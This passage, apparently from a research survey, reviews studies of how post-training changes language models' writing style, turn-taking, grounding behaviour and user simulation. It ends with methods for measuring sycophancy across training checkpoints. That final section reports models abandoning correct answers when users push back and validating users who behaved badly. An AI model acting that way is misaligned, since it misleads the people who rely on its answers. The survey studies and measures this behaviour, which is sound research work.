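Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that post-training does not cause the "AI voice". He counted 24 features that a text search can find, such as semicolons, "delve into", numbered lists and Markdown headings. Each model wrote 1,000 texts from 15 essay prompts on subjects such as remote work. For each feature, he divided the rate in the model's texts by the rate in a sample of its training data, or of the Pile if the developer had not published that data. The table shows the average ratio for four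 pairs of models.

| Pair | Base | Instruct | Change | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

No change is statistically significant. Mahapatra attributes the style to how people use the models. Users mostly ask for explanations, which contain more headings and lists than training data as a whole, and once a text has one heading, more are likely to follow. This is a good reason to expect a base model's essays to differ from its training data, but post-training may still add to the style, since three of the four averages more than doubled.

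The averages are too unstable to settle the question. In OLMo 2's Instruct model, headings occur at 2,097 times their rate in the training data, which contributes about 87 of the model's average of 104.6. The ratio is so large because Mahapatra's sample of Dolma has only about one heading per 2.4 million words. With the Pile's rate for headings, the same essays would give a ratio of about 2.6. The only decrease in the table also depends heavily on one feature. The Llama 3.1 base model uses "delve into" at 178 times its baseline rate, which contributes about 7.4 of its average of 12.39. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would have limited the influence of extreme ratios. The Mistral models are also mismatched, because the base model is version 0.3 and the Instruct model is version 0.2.

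A second study, *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), found that post-training can remove em dashes, a supposed mark of AI writing. Freeburg had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays of about 1,000 words. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the Instruct model used none in 9,241. Markdown features fell from 28 in the base model to 5 in the Instruct model. Four em dashes are too few to give a reliable rate for the base model, but the Instruct result is reliable, since two Llama Instruct models also used none in some 40,000 words of other essays.

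Em dash use differed in other developers' models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 used only 1.4. Gruber (2026) quotes an analysis in *The Economist* which found that, by August 2026, Claude was the only model that used more em dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer. A count of em dashes is therefore better evidence of a model's developer and release date than of how assistants write in general.

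Differences between the models probably explain little of the disagreement, because the studies by Reinhart and colleagues, Milička and colleagues, and Mahapatra all include Llama models. The choice of features matters more. Grammatical habits such as participial clauses changed in the same direction in all four assistant models that Reinhart and colleagues studied, whereas punctuation and stock phrases vary between developers. The counting method also matters. Mahapatra and Freeburg both had GPT-4o Mini write essays, but Mahapatra's ratio implies about 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while Freeburg counted 4.2.

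The prompts may account for much of the rest. Mahapatra's essay prompts call for the formal, informational prose that assistant models tend to drift towards anyway, which leaves less room for a difference to appear. Milička and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where fiction shifted strongly between the completion and chat versions while news and academic texts hardly changed. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI had also post-trained the completion version. A direct test would apply both sets of features to the same texts, half of them essays and half fiction.

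Until then, the evidence suggests that post-training affects grammar, at least when a model has to write in a register other than its own. Comparisons across model generations add little to this evidence. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues, 2026) found less varied grammar and vocabulary in newer, instruction-tuned models than in older, untuned ones, but the two groups differ in age as well as training.

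### Differences between assistants

A register can be described by its distance from human writing, but if there is a single assistant register, different assistants should also resemble one another. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested this in 18 models with 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Fifteen of the models came from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite families, with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The other three were recent models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The researchers removed any instructions about style or format from 279 open-ended questions and, after filtering, had at least 30 valid replies from each model to each question.

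Two of the measures are whether a reply opens with a stock phrase, such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question", and whether it closes with one, such as "I hope this helps". A Qwen model judged both. On yes-or-no measures like these, the distance between two replies is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so the average distance is the share of pairs that differ.

To put all 25 measures on one scale, Qiu and colleagues define a normalised similarity:

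$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

$D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two replies by the same model to the same question, and $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average between replies by different models to the same question. $D_{\text{random}}$ comes from 10,000 pairs drawn from all models and questions. If another model's reply is as close as a second reply from the same model, $N$ is 1. If it is no closer than a random reply, $N$ is 0. For stock openings,

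$$N=\frac{0.357-0.324}{0.357-0.068}\approx 0.11$$

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the whole reply | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Mix of word classes | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.715 |
| Has a list | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Has a heading | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
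| Has a stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Has a stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The models give answers with similar meanings and grammar, but they differ in whether they use headings, stock openings and stock closings. Stock openings and closings have the lowest $N$ of all 25 measures, partly because a habit such as saying "Sure!" depends little on the question. Random pairs of answers then differ hardly more than pairs that answer the same question, which pushes $N$ towards 0. Qiu and colleagues therefore treat $N$ as a ranking and report the raw distances with it.

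The raw distances also give a rough idea of how much the models differ. Suppose one model uses a stock opening with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$. Subtracting the average disagreement within each model from the disagreement between them leaves

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

For openings, this difference averages $0.324-0.068=0.256$, and its square root is about 0.51, so two assistants typically differ by around 50 percentage points in how often they begin with a stock phrase. For closings, the typical difference is about 45 points.

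Distances do not show how common a habit is. If a share $P$ of all replies has a stock opening, two random replies differ on this feature with probability $2P(1-P)$. A probability of 0.357 fits a share of about 23% or about 77%. A study of the turn-taking register should therefore report how often each model uses the feature.

Qiu and colleagues also asked eight people to judge 90 pairs of replies, with three ratings per pair. Judgments of overall similarity depended mostly on meaning, but form still mattered when meaning was held constant. When judging form, people responded to lists, headings and length. Sharing a stock opening or closing had almost no relation to the ratings, so these habits can identify a model without making its replies look very different to readers.

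Comparing embedding vectors of whole replies, as Karouzos and colleagues did, would also have missed most differences in form. The similarity of these vectors had a correlation of 0.42 with human judgments of meaning, compared with 0.61 for matching individual sentences. Its correlation with human judgments of form was only 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

From 2024 to 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but their distance in stock closings rose by 169% and in stock openings by 85%. Sentence-level distance in meaning rose by 10%, so the content became more alike only in broad outline. Each model's own replies became more uniform on most measures. The models compared across years differ in size and design as well as training, so these trends have no single clear cause.

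### Openings, closings and meaning at each training stage

To see where the differences arise, Qiu and colleagues used 263 of the questions to measure the distance between Olmo 3 Instruct 7B and Tülu 3 8B after each stage of post-training.

The base models needed three worked examples to answer reliably. The researchers ran one version with lists and bold type in the examples and another with this formatting removed. With unformatted examples, the quality filter rejected 24% of the Olmo base model's replies and 18% of those from Llama 3.1, Tülu 3's base model. With formatted examples, it rejected about 9% of each model's replies. Because the prompts differed from those for the later checkpoints, Qiu and colleagues treat the base models only as a point of reference.

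The two models' replies became closer in meaning during post-training. The embedding distance between the models was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so about nine-tenths of the fall took place during DPO. Individual sentences also became closer in meaning, and the wording overlapped more. But differences in stock openings, stock closings and headings became pronounced during SFT and were larger still by the end of RLVR. The models became more alike in how densely they used lists, while the gap in vocabulary variety widened after DPO and then narrowed.

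The embedding distance could have fallen without the two models moving towards each other, because it includes the variation within each model's own replies. Across the 18 models, that variation makes up more than half of the distance between replies from different models (0.101 of 0.176). Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO reduced the diversity of Olmo 3 Instruct's replies, which alone would bring them closer on average to Tülu 3's. Subtracting the average distance within each model, as in the calculation for openings, would separate this effect from any movement of the models towards each other.

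The training data may explain why meaning and conventions changed in different directions. GPT-4o selected the preferred replies for Tülu 3, while Qwen3 32B generated many of those for Olmo 3. Both methods probably favour replies that cover the expected points, but not necessarily the same greetings, formatting or sign-offs. The comparison covers only two training recipes, both from Ai2.

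## Testing how a model behaves across turns

Feature counts measure each reply separately. Turn-taking also depends on what comes before and after a reply, so testing it requires whole conversations and a rule for where each turn ends.

### Does the model stop?

Researchers can use a simple test to check whether a model ends its turn at the right point, without generating any text. They give the model questions paired with complete answers and measure the probability it assigns to the end-of-turn token after the last word of each answer. As a control, they also measure this probability after the earlier sentences in the answer, because a model that would stop anywhere also scores well at the end.

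Suppose an assistant model gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 0.92 at the end of a ten-sentence answer and 0.03 after each of the nine earlier sentences. The final probability is high, but the model would have stopped early with probability $1-0.97^9\approx 0.24$. The answers should come from people or a third model, since a model's own replies end where that model tends to stop.

Most base models have had no training on the end-of-turn token. They end a text with the end-of-text token or, in a labelled dialogue, by starting the next speaker's line. A fair measure of how likely a model is to end its turn therefore adds up the probabilities of all the endings the format allows. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a fine-tuned reasoning model that, when used with plain-text role labels, ended almost all its answers by starting a new "User:" line. Only a few ended with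 the end-of-text token, so a test that counted only that token would make it look as if the model hardly ever stops. With both endings blocked until it had closed its reasoning, the model ran to the token limit in 97% of samples and marked a median of 180 answers per sample as final.

Another option is to let the model write and count the replies that end before a generous length limit. This count can include base model replies that don't answer the prompt. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that base models sometimes add a short fragment to the prompt, or end at once because the text already looks complete. When asked to solve an overworked student's problem, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B added one more question to the prompt and offered no solution. Coding prompts that ended with the marker closing a block of code often got an empty reply.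 A stopping test should also record whether the output contained an answer.

Assistant models also sometimes fail by writing until they reach the token limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) prints parts of a 20,003-token reply by NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 to a garbled string. After about 400 tokens the model wrote that it should ask for clarification, but it then analysed the string until it reached the limit. Such cases are easy to miss in an average reply length, so the share of replies that reach the limit is worth reporting separately. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that these cases can also look like a lack of ability in scored tests.

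### Does it keep to its own role?

The usual measure is the share of outputs in which the model writes the user's next line. The researcher has to switch off any setting that cuts the text at a label such as "User:", or the share will be zero for every model. Only lines written before the end-of-turn token should count, because the template puts a user turn after that token. Requests for plays or interviews will produce false positives, because those replies should contain several speakers.

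For a base model in a question-and-answer format, this measure overlaps with the stopping test. Writing "Q:" after a complete answer is a reasonable way to end it, but if the software lets the model continue, the model will almost certainly write the next question too. The same output then counts as a success in the stopping test and a failure in this one. Separate rates for labels that appear after a complete answer and labels that appear before the answer is complete avoid this contradiction.

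Giving a model the user's role is a harder test. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had models play a user who has asked a multiple-choice question. The assistant, whose turns were written by GPT-4o, says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A model that stays in the user's role doesn't give one. GPT-4o stayed in the role in 38.9% of 2,000 conversations, GPT-4o mini in 80.2% and the Instruct version of Llama 3 8B in 63.3%, while three models trained to write as users did so in 91% to 98%. The scoring is somewhat strict because it counts naming one or two of the options as answering, and a real user might guess. Without a rate for human users, it is hard to say what a perfect score would be.

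Instructions alone may not be enough to change a model's role. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 kept to the user's part better when the labels in the chat history were swapped, so that the simulated user's messages occupied the "assistant" turns. In these models, some of the assistant's behaviour seems tied to the role label.

### Does it respond to what was said?

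People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words and constructions, which linguists call convergence. Researchers can use convergence to measure how much a reply depends on the previous turn without judging the reply's quality.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, measured convergence in eight matched pairs from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model took over one speaker's lines from the sixth turn of an existing dialogue. The dialogues came from English-learning websites, film scripts and radio interviews, and each reply could have at most 40 tokens. For length, the similarity between a reply of $a$ words and a previous turn of $b$ words is

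$$L=1-\frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

so an 8-word reply to a 12-word turn scores $1-4/20=0.8$. The other measures covered function words, shared vocabulary and repeated proper nouns.

The base models' replies generally resembled the previous turn more than the assistant models' replies did, and often more than the original human replies did. But the assistant models repeated proper nouns more often than the base models. Blevins and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning encourages a model to add new information, which would reduce the overlap in vocabulary.

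Some of the apparent convergence comes from both speakers leaving out the same kind of word. Two texts without quantifiers such as "some" match perfectly on quantifier use, even though neither speaker has adapted to the other. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored high on quantifiers partly because it seldom used them and only 27% of the turns it replied to contained any.

The study also compared each model's first reply with all five earlier turns. On most measures, the replies were more like the turns of the speaker whose part the model had taken over than like the other speaker's turns. The same was true of people's replies. This is evidence that the models kept to their roles, and it doesn't depend on spotting a label.

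#### The random-prime control

A reply can resemble the previous turn simply because it resembles most English text. To separate this effect from the previous turn's influence, a random-prime control compares the same reply with an unrelated turn from another conversation. "Prime" is psychologists' word for text that may have influenced what came next.

*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) applied this control to the replies that the eight pairs wrote for the English-learning dialogues. A parser broke each turn into grammatical rules. For example, "The reader reviewed the paper" uses the rule that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. That rule occurs in nearly every conversation, so sharing it is weak evidence that one turn influenced the other. Suppose the user's turn and an unrelated turn each contain ten rules, and two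 models reply to the user.

| Rules shared, out of ten (invented) | Base model's reply | Assistant model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| With the user's turn | 2 | 4 |
| With an unrelated turn | 1 | 3 |

The assistant's reply shares four of ten rules with the user's turn, twice as many as the base model's reply. But the assistant's reply also shares three rules with a turn the model never received, while the base model's shares one. For both models, the overlap is therefore one rule higher with the user's turn than with the unseen turn. The odds that a rule is shared are higher by a factor of $(2/8)/(1/9)=2.25$ for the base model and only $(4/6)/(3/7)\approx 1.56$ for the assistant.

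Eberstadt's results follow this pattern. Across the eight pairs, base models reused 14% to 17% of the grammar rules in the previous turn and assistant models reused 19% to 26%, with the assistant ahead in every pair. But the assistants' replies also overlapped more with unrelated turns. The odds of reuse were about 3.2 times as high for the real previous turn as for an unrelated one in base models, and about 2.4 times as high in assistants. Among replies with the same amount of grammatical structure, the assistants' odds of reusing a rule were about 40% lower than the base models'. So the extra overlap comes from assistants writing replies with more structure, and the previous turn's grammar seems to influence them less.

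This largely agrees with Blevins and colleagues, whose random baseline replaced the reply with a human turn and so did not remove the models' general tendencies. The cause remains somewhat uncertain because the real previous turn shares both topic and grammar with the reply. Eberstadt also found that the assistant's reply was closer in meaning to the previous turn in all eight pairs, but that comparison had no random-prime control.

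#### Real chat logs

Both studies placed models in conversations between people. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, turned to users' real conversations with ChatGPT in WildChat, and sampled up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. To measure each side separately, the study asks how much more often speaker $B$ uses a feature when speaker $A$ has just used it:

$$\text{Conv}(B\to A)=P(b=1\mid a=1)-P(b=1)$$

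If ChatGPT used a negation in 30% of all its replies and in 51% of its replies to messages that contained one, the score would be 0.21. The study found a score of about 0.21 for negation in English.

| Convergence in English | Common nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT towards users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users towards ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 |
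| People in technical-support chats | about 0.10 | about 0.02 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, and ChatGPT adapted far more to its users. This difference appeared in all eight languages and did not consistently grow or shrink during a conversation.

Topic and length probably account for much of the noun score. A user who asks about a Python function needs an answer that contains the word "function", and a long answer has more room for it. The technical-support chats cover similar questions but contain roughly a tenth as much text per conversation. The logs also include no base model, so we can't tell from them whether post-training produced the effect. The matched pairs suggest that strong convergence is already present after pretraining.

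### Does it check that it has understood?

A reply can be on topic and still rest on a wrong guess about what the user meant. People guard against this with what linguists call grounding acts, which establish that both parties understand each other. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted uses of three such acts. A clarifying question asks what the speaker meant, a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood, and an acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

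"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" compares how often people and GPT-3.5 use grounding acts, which check or show understanding, such as asking a clarifying question or acknowledging what the other person said. The study used 100 conversations each from emotional support, English teaching and charity fundraising. GPT-3.5 wrote an alternative to every turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, and GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts. On average, GPT-3.5's turns were 77.5% less likely than the human turns to contain one. In emotional support, the human supporters asked a clarifying question in 3.1% of turns, while GPT-3.5 never did.

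A model could match the human rate and still ask at the wrong moments. The study therefore also used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of turns on which the model and the person agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person asks follow-up questions in 28% of turns and a model in 11%. If each chose those turns at random, they would agree on $0.28\times0.11+0.72\times0.89\approx 67\%$ of all turns. Actual agreement on 71% would give a kappa of only about 0.12, close to GPT-3.5's score for follow-up questions. People who filled in the same turns had an average kappa of about 0.38, so even a second person would often have chosen a different act.

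To find the stage responsible, they trained Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO, and saved ten checkpoints in each stage.

| Share of emotional-support turns | People | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Agreement with people showed no trend during SFT but fell during DPO for all three acts, with correlations between training steps and kappa of −0.70 to −0.89. The rates at which the model used the acts moved in different directions. Acknowledgements became more common than in human turns but matched human use less well, so DPO would have seemed to make the model more attentive if they had only been counted.

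The decline in follow-up questions probably comes from the preference data, where questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. DPO reinforces whatever separates the two groups. Judges who see one reply at a time have little reason to favour a question whose benefit comes a turn later. The flat line across SFT checkpoints is limited evidence about the effect of SFT, because it does not show how the base model would have scored.

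Prompting did not solve the problem. When GPT-3.5 was instructed to ask questions and acknowledge feelings, the share of its turns with follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate, but kappa reached only 0.26.

These models are now old, but the method of measuring them is still useful. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,740 tasks. About a quarter of them need no grounding act, so a model can't score well by always asking questions. People rarely ask for clarification. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count of 418 clarification requests in 11,800 turns of transcribed British English, or 3.5%. At that rate, a test with a few hundred turns would contain only about ten requests.

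Users' ratings are a risky substitute for such counts. *Is That Clear?* (2026) argues that answering a clarifying question may make people feel understood and so less inclined to check the model's next answer for errors.

### Does it anticipate the other party?

*Beyond the Assistant Turn*, by Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, tests the user turns that a model generates. The model first answers a question. The researchers then open a user turn in the chat template, and the same model generates the text without being instructed to act as a user. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, receives the whole conversation and classifies whether the new turn reacts to something specific in it. A turn doesn't count if it repeats the prompt, continues the assistant's answer or starts an unrelated task.

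The experiment covered eight Qwen3.5 models, two gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7. The table shows results for six of the Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

| Qwen3.5 model | Correct answers | Genuine follow-ups, greedy | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| 2B | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
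| 9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| 122B | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| 397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

Accuracy rises with model size, but the follow-up rate stays near zero under greedy decoding and has no clear relation to size at temperature 1. The models can evidently produce follow-ups, but these are rarely their most likely continuation. Results also depend on the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-20b reached 47% at temperature 1.

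Each model family tends to fail differently. Qwen3.5 models repeated the original prompt in 78.5% of cases, and gpt-oss models repeated or continued the assistant's answer in 70.2%. GLM-4.7 most often wrote planning notes. In one example, it began the user's turn by describing "a thinking process" for writing the résumé the user had requested.

A low score could mean only that the user had nothing left to say, since a real user might well leave or ask something else after a correct answer to a math problem about eggs. The researchers therefore changed the assistant's turn in ways that call for a reaction. In one control, they cut off the last quarter of the answer or the last 25 tokens, whichever was longer. On GSM8K, genuine follow-ups such as "Complete your answer" rose from 1.0% to 55.0% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24.2% for gpt-oss-120b, but stayed at 0% for Qwen3.5 27B.

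The other control added a general question, such as "What do you think?", to the answer. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, this raised gpt-oss-120b's rate of genuine follow-ups from 1.3% to 25.7%. GLM-4.7 changed 99% of its user turns but gained almost no genuine follow-ups, while Qwen3.5 27B changed only 6.3% of its turns. The measure therefore responds to the conversation, and questions that leave nothing to add don't fully explain the Qwen models' low scores.

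Training on collaborative conversations also raised the rate. The researchers made about 5,000 multi-turn examples from 200 hard mathematics problems and trained Qwen3.5 2B on them, using either SFT or reinforcement learning that rewarded conversation quality.

| Qwen3.5 2B | Correct on GSM8K | Follow-ups, IFBench | Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond | Follow-ups, health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
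| Before | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| After SFT | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% |

The model learned to write better user turns even though the SFT loss counted only the assistant's words. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell by a third. Scores for health conversations, which used existing multi-turn exchanges, start much higher than those in the other columns. Testing with single benchmark questions probably makes models look worse at writing user turns than they are in ordinary conversation.

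The results also depend on the judge model. GPT-5.4 mini matched human annotators on 90.5% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.73. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano matched them on 73% and gave some models higher scores than GPT-5.4 mini did. On the health conversations, it gave gpt-oss-120b a follow-up rate of 21.2%, compared with 4.8% from GPT-5.4 mini.

All eleven models had gone through post-training, so the study can't show whether post-training creates the ability to write the user's turns, weakens it or leaves it unused.

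### Models trained to play the user

Naous and colleagues addressed that question more directly by training models to play the user. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B on 343,951 WildChat conversations to predict the user's turns. Each example began with a short summary of what the user wanted. After the last assistant turn, the model had to produce a special token that ends the conversation. They called the resulting models UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b.

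The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average $-\log p$ per token. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among seven equally likely tokens. The table gives perplexities on real users' turns from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations.

| Model | 1B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 53.5 | 40.9 |
| Instruct | 20.8 | 36.3 |
| UserLM, trained from base | 10.3 | 7.4 |
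| User model trained from Instruct | 18.5 | 27.3 |

Before any user training, the assistant models predicted users' words better than the base models did. This may reflect familiarity with the format more than knowledge of users, since base models are trained on little text that contains role markers or instructions to act as a user. After user training, the models that had started from base models predicted users' words better than those that had started from assistant models. Naous and colleagues conclude that a base model is neutral and can learn either role. Post-training for the assistant's role then makes the user's role harder to learn, at least with this data.

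The trained models were also better at ending conversations where the real user had. UserLM-8b scored 63.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and premature endings, while assistant models instructed to play the user scored between 1.4 and 15.3. A detector of AI-written text rated the assistants' user turns 0% to 3% human-like on average, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b and 90% for real users.

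A more realistic simulated user makes the assistant's task harder. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Part of the drop may come from changes to the tasks, since UserLM-8b was far more likely than GPT-4o to add demands that weren't in the original, such as a particular function name. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares its successor, UserLM-2.0, with recent assistants such as GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro playing the user, and with a model trained by reinforcement learning to match users' goals, opinions and emotions.

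### A matched test of user turns

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) provides much of the design for a test that includes base models. It takes seven matched pairs of base and assistant models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, gives each model a real conversation that stops just before a human turn, and samples eight versions of that turn. The base models receive the dialogue as plain text, while the assistants also receive an instruction to simulate the user. A test based on this design should run both models in each pair with and without the instruction, in plain text and in the chat template, to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the weights.

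The assistant's replies in the conversation should be the same for every model. If each model answered first, as in the tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a base model's rambling answer would change the conversation it then has to continue. The judge should also score the real users' turns, without knowing which turns are real, because not every human message is a follow-up. The test needs to cover several temperatures because the Qwen3.5 results changed so much between greedy decoding and temperature 1.

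Testing checkpoints from each training stage would then show when the ability changes. SFT usually leaves the user's words out of the loss. A second SFT run from the same base model, on the same data but with those words included in the loss, would test whether leaving them out causes the change.

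## Running behavioural batteries on each training stage

A behavioural battery is a fixed set of tests, each measuring one tendency, that researchers give in the same way to every model they compare. Running it on the base model and each later checkpoint shows when a tendency appears and which stages strengthen or weaken it. The best-studied tendency is sycophancy, agreeing with the user against the evidence. Two studies from 2026 measured it in the same Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints and reached conclusions that seem incompatible, largely because their test items put different kinds of pressure on the model.

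### Choosing tendencies and writing items

Sycophancy is too broad to test as a single behaviour. A model may withdraw a correct answer when challenged, side with an opinion the user has stated, or reassure a user who has behaved badly, and doing one doesn't mean it will do the others. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing test for each. In SycEval, the user disputes the model's answer to a maths or medical question. In a set of opinion questions by Perez and colleagues, the user gives a short biography that includes an opinion, then asks which of two positions the model supports. ELEPHANT consists mainly of requests for advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

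Assistant models, like base models, can be very sensitive to wording, so each test item needs several wordings. In one experiment in *Chunky Post-Training*, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected a true sum in all 20 tries when the question was "Is 2+5=7?" and in none when it was "2+5=7?". Blank and colleagues averaged their main sycophancy measure over eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake."

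Neutral controls are the same items without the pressure. For a challenge test, the control could be a polite request to answer again. For an opinion test, it could be the same question from a user who states no opinion. It also helps to challenge wrong answers, because a model that switched equally often whether its answer was right or wrong would be ignoring the evidence. The final Tülu 3 model gave up a correct answer in 45.7% of SycEval's challenges, but when its answer was wrong and the user supplied the right one, it switched 76.4% of the time. In multiple-choice items, the agreeable option should be A in half the items and B in the other half, so that a bias toward one letter cancels out.

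It is hard to test every checkpoint on the same items, because a model can only abandon a correct answer when challenged if it gave one in the first place. Blank and colleagues put 14,042 multiple-choice questions to all 49 models in their study and found only 1,032 that every model answered correctly, of which they used 1,000. This allowed them to compare the models on identical questions, but those questions are easy, and models may abandon correct answers more often on hard ones. Yang and colleagues instead challenged each checkpoint on the questions it had answered correctly, so the questions differed somewhat between checkpoints.

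Researchers should choose the prompt, sampling settings and judge model in advance. They should also include the base model where possible, since it may already show some tendencies, such as refusal.

### Scoring probabilities and scoring text

One way to score an item is to offer two options and read the probability of each from the network. With $p_a$ for the option that agrees with the user and $p_d$ for the other, the score is

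$$P(\text{agree})=\frac{p_a}{p_a+p_d}$$

This requires no sampling or judge model, but it ignores the probability of any other continuation. Suppose a base model gives the agreeing option 2%, the other option 1%, and everything else 97%. The formula gives 67%, which looks like a clear preference but is based on only 3% of the probability. A study should therefore also report the total $p_a+p_d$.

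The total probability a model puts on the valid answers depends heavily on the prompt. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with an unfinished line of JSON, a format for structured data, so that the next token had to be the decision. They had to drop the versions written in ordinary language because their base models put too little probability on the valid answers. Assistant models can have the same problem. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, base models given five worked examples put nearly all their probability on the two option letters, while the final Olmo 3 model, with its chat template and no examples, put only 33% on them.

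A base model may also prefer one label regardless of the item. Yang and colleagues showed each model 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and asked for a one-word verdict. SmolLM3's base model cleared 0.2% of the writers, and Olmo 3's cleared 99.7%. Each model gave almost the same label to every post, but these rates could be misread as sternness in SmolLM3 and extreme sycophancy in Olmo 3. Adding posts whose writers the forum had cleared would reveal the label preference, because a model that always gives the same label gets one group right and the other wrong.

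Scoring free text lets a model answer in its own way, but broken replies affect the result. In ELEPHANT, a judge model labels whether a reply to a request for advice validates the user's feelings. Yang and colleagues calculated the base models' rates once with all replies and once with only the coherent ones that addressed the user's situation.

| Replies that validate the user | Base, all replies | Base, coherent replies | After SFT, all replies |
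|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 22.0% | 36.9% | 80.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 26.4% | 47.1% | 83.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.9% | 43.9% | 64.9% |

Incoherent replies rarely validate the user, so including them makes a base model look less sycophantic. For Olmo 3, sycophancy rises at SFT by 57.5 points when all replies are counted and by 36.8 when only coherent ones are. The smaller figure is fairer but still uncertain, because only 36% of the base model's replies passed the coherence filter and they may have come from the easier requests. Scoring the SFT model on those same requests would settle this.

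The rule for handling unusable replies can also produce a meaningless score. An intermediate SmolLM3 checkpoint never gave a readable verdict on the forum posts, yet it scored a perfect 0% for sycophancy because the rule counted unreadable verdicts as non-sycophantic.

### How certain is a difference?

Suppose a checkpoint agrees with a user's false claim on 22% of 400 items before DPO and on 46% of 400 items afterwards. The difference is 24 points. If the two samples are independent, its standard error is

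$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.22\times0.78}{400}+\frac{0.46\times0.54}{400}}\approx 0.032$$

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 18 to 30 points.

If both checkpoints received the same 400 items, the samples aren't independent, and a paired calculation is usually more precise. Suppose the model agreed only after DPO on 110 items and only before DPO on 14. The difference is still $(110-14)/400=24\%$, but the standard error is now

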